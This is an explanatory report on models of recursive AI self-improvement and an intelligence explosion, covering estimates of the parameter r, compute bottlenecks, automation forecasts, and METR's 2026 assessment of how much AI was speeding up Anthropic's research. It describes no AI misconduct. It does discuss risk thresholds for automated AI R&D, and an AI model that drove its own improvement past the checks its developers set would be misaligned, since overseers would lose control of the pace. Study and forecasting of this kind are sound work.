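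The alternatives are at an early stage. The head of one start-up compared today's general world models to GPT-2, and the first-person video they need is much scarcer than text. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 for a company that aims to train AI entirely through its own experience. Silver's AlphaZero is an impressive precedent, since it beat the strongest chess programs without studying human games. But chess has an automatic check for who won. A system that learns only from experience would need some measure of success for everything it does, so fuzzy tasks, which have no such check, would be an even bigger problem for it.

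Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said OpenAI's proof invents a completely new construction. This weakens one version of the argument. Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, compares a language model to a net that always has some holes, however finely it is woven, and doubts that such a model can come up with truly new ideas by itself.

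Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. If so, current models might still help researchers find them. Some forecasters treat mathematics as a preview of what AI will do for AI research. Programs can score many AI experiments, just as they can check proofs, but the analogy is imperfect because AI research also depends on research taste, which is close to the skills that Hong found weakest.

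## Models of how fast AI could automate its own improvement (2025 to 2026)

### Good's argument and the number r

I. J. Good predicted an intelligence explosion in 1965, but he didn't work out how much each machine would improve on the last or how long each improvement would take. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, their total would be less than twice the first.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that an intelligence explosion may not follow even if AI can do all the research, because ideas may become harder to find or something else the process needs may run short. Ideas do become harder to find in most fields. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed many more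 researchers just to keep improving at the same rate.

In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who works at the research group Forethought, reduced this contest to one number, $r$. It is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software here means everything that makes AI better on the same chips, such as algorithms and training methods.

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When software doubles in efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But the next doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the last one did. It therefore takes

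$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

times as long. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the next ones go as follows:

| $r$ | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3.0 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 0.7 | 6 months | 8.1 months | 10.9 months |

Progress speeds up without any new chips when $r$ is above 1, which is called a software intelligence explosion, and continues but keeps slowing down when $r$ is below 1. At $r = 2$, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into about 20 months, which is impossible. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* therefore sets an upper limit on how good software can get.

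When $r$ is just above 1, progress accelerates so slowly that it hardly counts as an explosion. At $r = 2$, progress becomes ten times faster after about 18 months, when software is 100 times more efficient. At $r = 1.07$, the same speed-up takes about ten years and requires software to become roughly two quadrillion times more efficient. Software might reach its limits long before then, and the supply of chips is unlikely to stay fixed for ten years.

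### Estimates of r

AI has never done all of its own research, so researchers estimate $r$ from years when people did the research. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that efficiency grew by 0.92 per year on a logarithmic scale (about 2.5-fold) and research staff by 0.86 (about 2.4-fold), which gives an $r$ of 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

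Tadepalli also collected earlier estimates. Erdil and colleagues (2024) used the history of chess programs, and Davidson and Houlden used computer vision. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, looked at several areas of AI, including language models.

| Estimate | Central value of $r$ | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Chess programs |
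| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Mainly the cost of running language models |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Language models |
| Eth and Davidson | – | 1 to 4 | Several fields |

Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges run from clearly below 1 to clearly above it. At the bottom of Tadepalli's range, each doubling would take 2.3 times as long as the last. At the top, each doubling would take a third less time than the last.

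Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, calculate from Ho and Whitfill's central values that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back. With a first doubling of 6 months, the formula gives 19 months at $r = 1.9$ but more than four years at $r = 1.2$. The calculation must therefore start from a faster pace, presumably because full automation would itself cause a jump in the pace of progress.

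All of these estimates have serious weaknesses. Published figures for efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten. Many of them measure how much compute it takes to train a model to a given level, but the number of AI researchers that a set of chips can run depends on how much compute a model uses when running. Tadepalli's main figure does measure running efficiency, but it comes from the prices of a few open models on one science test over a short period. Used alone, this figure would raise $r$ to 1.36.

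Research effort is no easier to measure, because a count of staff leaves out the rapidly growing supply of chips that progress also depended on. The value of $r$ could also fall as researchers use up the easy gains, such as deleting duplicated text from training data. Ho and Whitfill conclude that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

### Why more copies may not be enough

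The formula treats doubling the number of researchers as equivalent to making each researcher twice as good. Tadepalli objects that this implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The same problem arises with copies of an AI that can't do part of the job.

Tadepalli's own model divides research into tasks. AI can improve by becoming more efficient at tasks it already does or by taking on new ones, but neither is enough alone. Suppose AI can do 80% of the work, people have to do the rest, and extra work on one task can't make up for a lack of it on another. Research then goes at most five times as fast, however efficient AI becomes. If AI takes on more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work.

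Each kind of improvement has its own $r$, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. Tadepalli's figures are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for new tasks. In 200,000 simulations with randomly varied inputs, both were above 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli stresses that this percentage depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it is not the probability of an explosion. Uncertainty about efficiency growth affected the results more than everything else combined.

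The figure for new tasks may be too high. Tadepalli estimated it from the lengths of 96 METR tasks, assuming that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. On that assumption, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people, so three doublings would leave 6%. METR's tasks are well defined, and a program can score them. If choosing what to investigate is much harder to automate than these tasks, taking on new tasks could be the bottleneck instead.

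Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI was already improving itself fast enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They estimated that this would require each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual gain at about 9%, based on companies' reports of how much AI was helping their engineers. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold gain in productivity and 15% to a fourfold one. They describe the calculation as rough and think the actual gain per point has been rising.

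### Running out of chips for experiments

AI researchers need computing power, called experiment compute, to test their ideas. If its supply is fixed, a much larger workforce may spend most of its time waiting for results.

Economists describe how far one input can replace another with a production function. A common version is called Cobb-Douglas. With equal weights on labour $L$ and experiment compute $K$, research output is

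$$F = K^{0.5}L^{0.5}.$$

Ten times the labour with the same compute gives $10^{0.5}$, or 3.2 times the output. A more general version includes the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily one input replaces the other:

$$F = \left(0.5\,K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + 0.5\,L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}.$$

When $\sigma$ is 0.5, ten times the labour gives $1/(0.5 + 0.05)$, or about 1.8 times the output. Even unlimited labour can at most double output ($1/0.5$). As $\sigma$ approaches 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, and above 1, labour can easily replace compute.

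| Labour, with compute fixed | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 0.83$ | $\sigma = 1$ (Cobb-Douglas) | $\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 10 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | no limit | no limit |

This is why a company can report a large labour uplift, meaning AI makes its researchers' own work much faster, while AI progress speeds up far less.

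Any value of $\sigma$ below 1 puts a ceiling on how much AI labour can speed up software progress, but the ceiling can be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a value equivalent to 0.83, with which unlimited AI labour would make progress about 30 times faster. That pace would transform the field, even though progress would eventually stop accelerating. However, getting close to the ceiling would take an enormous workforce, since a thousandfold increase in labour gives only a tenfold speed-up.

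*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated $\sigma$ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If companies respond to a 1% fall in the relative cost of compute by using more than 1% more compute per employee, $\sigma$ is above 1. The estimate was 2.58, which would mean that labour can easily replace compute.

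They then repeated the analysis on the assumption that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading models. Those models have grown so much that a company can run far fewer such experiments than you would expect from its total compute. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

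The data can't show which version is right. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For research compute, Whitfill and Wu relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. The assumed ratio fixes the number of large experiments a company could run, an input in the second version. When they calculated chip prices differently, the first estimate fell from above 1 (2.58) to below it (0.89).

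The ratio of chips to researchers has changed enormously without stopping progress, which is evidence against a very low elasticity of substitution between the two. This evidence is weaker if progress depends on large experiments, because their number has probably changed much less. It therefore matters a lot how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research might improve the method. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale are roughly the ones that take the most compute to find and validate. If that pattern continues, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would mostly find the less valuable improvements.

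Two other limits could slow self-improvement even if companies had enough chips for experiments. Training a leading model can take three months or more, so software couldn't keep doubling every few weeks if each improvement required a new training run. Companies can shorten the wait by improving an existing model further, but nobody knows how much progress that would allow. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also raises the possibility that self-improvement will fizzle out because evaluation can't be scaled up fast enough without losing quality. AI research includes tasks where success is hard to measure, and a company that can't tell whether its newest model has better judgement will have trouble training the next one to improve on it.

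### A simple model of automation

Most of these calculations describe what happens after AI takes over the research, but forecasters also want to know when that will be. METR's simple model, which gives a date of around 2032 for 99% automation, has only eight parameters. It assumes that people remain the bottleneck on every task that AI can't do. If AI does a share $f$ of the work, people can concentrate on the rest, and their labour goes

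$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

times as far. At 50% automation this is a factor of 2, at 90% it is 10, and at 99% it is 100.

Research output rises much less than labour, because the model combines labour with compute in a Cobb-Douglas function and gives labour a fairly small weight. With a weight of 0.2, within METR's range, a hundredfold gain in labour multiplies output by only 2.5. The model still predicts 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035, because the supply of compute keeps growing and automation continues beyond 99%.

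METR deliberately chose several assumptions that slow the progress its model predicts, including that AI never reaches full automation and that its research taste gets no separate boost. Even so, METR's Thomas Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That conclusion depends on the starting values, which Kwa describes as educated guesses. One is that software efficiency was growing fivefold per year in January 2026, well above Tadepalli's estimate of 2.5-fold growth.

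### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 has 33 parameters. Its main inputs are projections of the leading company's compute and human workforce, together with METR's time horizons. Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and their colleagues divide the process into three stages:

1. They extend the time-horizon trend to a guessed threshold for the Automated Coder (AC). They adjust it for slower growth in compute and staff, which delays the date, and for help from AI, which brings it forward.
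2. Automated coding speeds up research, and AI's research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's. This produces the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).
3. AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence or runs into limits. Better coding matters less and less at this point because experiment compute is scarce, so most of the acceleration has to come from choosing better experiments.

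For the third stage, the AI Futures Project asks whether better taste alone could make each doubling of the speed-up from AI take less time than the last. This is similar to asking whether $r$ is above 1, but it concerns the quality of researchers instead of their number. With Lifland's median values, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before, but in 38% of the simulations the doublings got faster. New chips also keep arriving in this model, so progress towards superintelligence can continue even when better taste alone isn't enough to speed up the doublings.

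The new model gave much later dates than the one behind *AI 2027*. With every parameter at its median value, a superhuman coder arrived in December 2031 instead of January 2027. The group traced the five-year difference to four changes:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speed-ups from AI before it fully automates coding | About 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of time horizons | About 1 year |
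| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | About 1 year |
| Counting experiment compute as an input | About 1 year |

Part of the two-year delay came from correcting a basic mistake. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled research effort, the growth rate of software also doubled permanently. With diminishing returns, that doubling of effort gives growth a boost that fades as ideas get harder to find. Most of the five years therefore came from fixing the model, and fairly little from news about AI.

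Lifland and Kokotajlo adjust the model's output. Lifland made his date about a year and a half later, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. But he raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of AC from the model's 43% to 60%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production.

The results are very sensitive to the shape of the time-horizon curve, as titotal had found with the earlier model. METR reports that changing one parameter, which controls whether successive doublings get easier, could move the forecast for AC from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo found that switching from a superexponential curve to a plain exponential one delayed the forecast by five years, to 2034. If the horizon doubled every four months, as it seemed to be doing in the reasoning-model era, the forecast was 2030 even with a plain exponential curve.

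The AI Futures Project argued for a superexponential curve on the grounds that an AI able to outdo people on tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. In the comments on its post, a reader trained in physics objected that a career contains perhaps ten years of programming, so an AI that reliably completed ten-year tasks would already be superhuman. Its horizon could keep growing exponentially without ever becoming infinite, much as chess programs kept improving at a steady rate long after they overtook people.

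Kokotajlo answered with a toy model in which people and AI both achieve more when they have more time. Once AI gains more from each extra hour than people do, people never catch up, and AI's time horizon is infinite. He still accepted that someone could reasonably combine an exponential curve with a lower threshold for AC. Guesses about the curve and the threshold can offset each other, and measured time horizons don't help much in choosing between them.

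### How the dates moved in 2026

In early 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for AC from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. The AI Futures Project explained that METR's revised tasks showed a faster trend and that new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had stayed on it. Both forecasters had previously assumed that the horizon doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now assumed 4 months and Lifland 4.5.

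Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought AC would require from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon keeps doubling every 4 months, that change alone brings the date for AC forward by about 6 months. The change reflects his judgement of a product more than any measurement, although coding agents were popular, with Claude Code earning over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

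In August the group reduced its reliance on time horizons. Its preferred measure became coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest version assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, so the time until AC is

$$d\,\log_2\frac{U_{AC}-1}{U_{now}-1},$$

where $d$ is the doubling time and $U$ is the uplift. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at AC. That makes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts AC in about May 2028.

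The date depends more on the doubling time than on the starting point. If the uplift in August was really only 1.2, AC would arrive about a year later, while lengthening the doubling time from 5 months to 10 would add 21 months. The group based its estimate of the doubling time partly on surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up, and people may overestimate how much a tool helps them. This would affect the trend mainly if the exaggeration grew over time.

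The group also tried extrapolating AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods, based on uplift, revenue and time horizons, gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the parameters for each method, and the group acknowledged that its existing views might have influenced the choices.

Two other changes in August affect comparisons with older forecasts. The model now includes the time needed to train a new AI on improved methods, which makes very fast transitions less likely. The forecasters also agreed to assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, after finding that they had interpreted the question differently. Brendan Halstead, a new contributor, got a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 from the model. He thought that was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

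### What researchers and forecasters expected

Few surveys ask directly about AI speeding up its own development. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites two earlier interview studies, which covered eight and five researchers. Samples this small can show which arguments researchers find important, but not how common each opinion is.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated how likely AI was to soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with an excellent record of predicting world events. For scenarios in which AI beats human researchers on month-long projects, the estimate was 18%.

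Making six years of progress in two is a threefold speed-up. In a Cobb-Douglas model that weights labour and compute equally and holds compute fixed, this would require nine times as much research labour. Forecasters who think labour and compute are poor substitutes for each other could therefore expect AI to do most of the research and still doubt that progress would triple.

Survey forecasts of AI's progress in mathematics in 2026 were poor. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They gave a median estimate of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and the proof of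 the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared a range of forecasts with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Several of the forecasts came from LEAP, a panel that collects predictions from AI experts, superforecasters and the public.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
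| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
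| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate progress. Todd found that things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

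*AI 2027* also did well by this standard. The AI Futures Project estimates that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low, at $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

Todd blames his errors partly on the faster trend that began in 2024. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether it would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Many other forecasters may have done the same. If so, their errors amount to one mistake about one trend, which is less damning than many separate ones. By the same reasoning, *AI 2027* may have done well largely because it assumed the fast trend would continue.

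These results also test forecasts about the next year or two better than they test models of an intelligence explosion. Extending the recent trend was enough to beat most forecasters on these questions, without any assumption about $r$ or the supply of chips for experiments. Forecasters did better at judging how quickly AI would change the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and Todd found that they were right.

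## How much AI was speeding up AI research in 2026

Anyone modelling AI self-improvement needs to estimate how much AI already helps its developers. For most of 2026, these estimates came mainly from AI companies' own code counts and staff surveys. On 5 November, METR published an estimate based on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Forecasters revised their predictions about superintelligence within days, and researchers began to argue over how much of the speed-up AI had caused.

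### What the companies counted

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* highlighted that Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May, and that the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they were producing about four times as much as they would without Claude.

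Eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to convert one into the other with a Cobb-Douglas formula that splits a researcher's work into coding and everything else. Suppose coding took up a share $\beta$ of working time before AI, code output has since grown by a factor $M$, and AI is no help with anything else. The researcher's total output then grows by

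$$U = M^{\beta}.$$

With half the time spent on coding, this gives a total output of $8^{0.5}$, or 2.8. Total output stays between 2.75 and 2.91 whether coding is a better or worse substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved time to other tasks, so AI must have made coding more than 20 times faster to produce eight times the code. If it is a good substitute, they will have spent more time coding, so a fivefold speed-up is enough.

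The weak point of Kwa's estimate is the code count. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI, although the uncertainty was large. Correcting for that would lower Kwa's estimate to about 2. People also use AI to write things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page that charts a project's tasks. But Anthropic's code output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times in spring 2026. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so wordier code can't explain much of the rise. Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents, and noted that others at METR disagreed.

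An uplift of that size would not double the pace of research, because researchers also need compute for experiments. Kwa used a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which research output is proportional to

$$(\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}.$$

An uplift of 2.8 then makes research 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take an uplift of 3.5. This fits Anthropic's statement in April that AI's contribution was still "well short of" a doubling.

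OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, reports that by mid-August the company's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked. Before June, the agents had worked less than the staff did. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents per day, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. The number of experiments per experimenter was at its highest since tracking began in January 2025.

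These are mostly measures of effort. An agent that spends all night on something a person could do in an hour adds a full day to OpenAI's total. OpenAI also pointed out that its compute had grown a lot, which would have led to more experiments anyway. People still set the direction, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. When agents succeeded at tasks of four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention more than half the time. OpenAI still said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

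A second OpenAI post followed on 18 November. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents could now finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but they failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the models. Agents may therefore be able to monitor a training run without being able to write the code it depends on.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also from September, proposed that companies track how much of their research is done by AI, how well people oversee their agents, and how they divide up their compute. The division of compute became central to the argument over METR's report.

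### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the project from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data covered unreleased models, which METR did not try itself. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no money.

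The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared AECI's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
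| Scores of models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

At 1.9 times the old pace, one year brings nearly as much progress as two years did before. The lower figure for all developers may mean that the index underrates Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the acceleration. It could also reflect differences in how much companies tune their models to benchmarks. All of these figures are for tasks with clear answers, where reward training works best, and METR was unsure how far they apply to other work.

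The unreleased models continue the steeper trend, which rules out a single jump with no other change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), notes that someone who looked only at public models could see such a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models. A jump and faster growth could still both have occurred. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart and found that the scores also fit a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Training a larger model could cause such a jump, in which case AI would explain less of the acceleration.

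METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thought other causes had helped start the acceleration in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them. AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

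Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Even with the full data, METR found several plausible interpretations for much of it. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capabilities. The AECI scores give the doubling some public support, but almost the only public evidence for the 80% figure is METR's own statement.

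Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest pace of progress sustained before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In August the company published a document saying that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. According to Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic stated in a securities filing in the week of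 METR's assessment that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra judged from the assessment that it already had.

### Working back to the uplift for researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimated how much more, starting from the fact that capabilities grow through both training compute and better algorithms. Call their normal contributions to yearly growth $c$ and $a$. If training compute stays on trend and total growth doubles, algorithms have to make up the whole difference:

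$$c + a' = 2(c + a), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{a'}{a} = 2 + \frac{c}{a}.$$

Algorithmic progress has to be 2.5 times faster if compute normally contributes half as much as algorithms, and 3 times faster if they contribute equally. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

Algorithmic progress depends on labour and experiments. In a Cobb-Douglas model that weights the two equally and keeps experiment compute on trend, the labour uplift must be the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times.

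As ideas get harder to find, the uplift must keep growing to hold the new pace. Allowing for this, Cotra estimated that after several months at that pace Anthropic would need an uplift of perhaps 10, but stressed that the figure could be substantially higher or lower. A tenfold uplift means that each researcher does ten days of work per day. Ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because people working in parallel duplicate effort and have to wait for one another's results.

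In October, Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure, estimating the uplift from the company's internal models at about 12. Cotra thought the two figures agreed surprisingly well.

The agreement is not strong evidence, because the figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls that staff answered with emoji, and METR gave them very little weight. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) had already criticised the small sample and the wording of the questions. Self-reports can even get the direction wrong. METR found in 2025 that programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, though those programmers were less used to AI tools than Anthropic's staff are.

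Cotra's figure also depends heavily on the weights. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour instead of 0.5, making algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times faster requires an uplift of 3.5 to 7.4, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. But the figure depends most on the assumption that experiment compute stayed on trend.

### The case for compute

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later doubted them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) pointed out that METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute that researchers use for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times faster with no extra help from AI. Anthropic would also have had strong reason to provide more experiment compute, because chips become a better investment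 if researchers can write and launch experiments much faster.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, worked this out six days later. Suppose AI multiplies labour by $K$ and the company multiplies research compute by $K$ to match. Output then grows by

$$K^{0.55} \times K^{0.45} = K.$$

Tripling algorithmic progress would take an uplift of only 3, compared with 7.4 if compute stays on trend. An uplift of 3 is not far above the 2.5 that Kwa had inferred from Anthropic's code in the spring, and it makes the tenfold figure unnecessary.

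Labour and compute would then be credited in a 55 to 45 ratio. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, gives the resulting split as 44% for AI, 36% for compute and 20% for the causes METR had already set aside. Some of METR's interviews are consistent with this. One Anthropic researcher described being limited only by ideas and compute, no longer by code.

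Tadepalli considered several replies. Extra chips get more expensive as a company needs more of them, since it has to outbid others or take them from paying customers. This would reduce compute's share, but AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5 times with every doubling. Anthropic may also have been slow to move its chips, but METR's figure would hold only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment in a year. OpenAI's experience suggests that chips can be moved quickly, although taking them from customers would be harder. When new security rules restricted work on OpenAI's Astra model in August, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, and researchers used about 85% of the freed capacity on other models.

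The size of the required increase is a better reason for doubt. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic's research compute normally grew fourfold per year, as its spending does, it would have to grow twelvefold to end a year at three times its trend. Anthropic may have achieved part of that growth, but probably not all of it. We can't tell how much research compute grew from the spending total, because it includes chips that serve customers.

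Some of the disagreement is about what the percentage means. Suppose AI triples research labour and extra chips triple research compute, and the two have equal weight, so that algorithmic progress triples. Either one alone would make progress 1.7 times faster. Removing either one therefore loses nearly two thirds of the gain, so the two shares add up to more than 100%. And if Anthropic added the chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI could get credit for the whole gain. Tadepalli suspects that METR counted this way.

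Whether the speed-up required extra research compute matters for forecasts because chips could run short. If AI produced the speed-up without extra compute, it could continue on existing chips, as a software intelligence explosion requires. If each further speed-up needs a matching increase in chips, progress can accelerate only as fast as a company can obtain them, and governments could slow it by capping research compute.

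### What researchers would give up for AI

Tadepalli's other line of attack was that large uplifts imply choices nobody would make. In Greenblatt's model, a company whose researchers get an uplift of $U$ from AI should be willing to give up a share $f$ of its research compute to keep it, where

$$(1-f)^{0.45} = U^{-0.55}.$$

With an uplift of 7, the figure Tadepalli used in an earlier analysis of METR's report, $f$ is 91%. On similar assumptions, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. That would put Anthropic close to the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, but METR found that AI still couldn't do the most important work alone.

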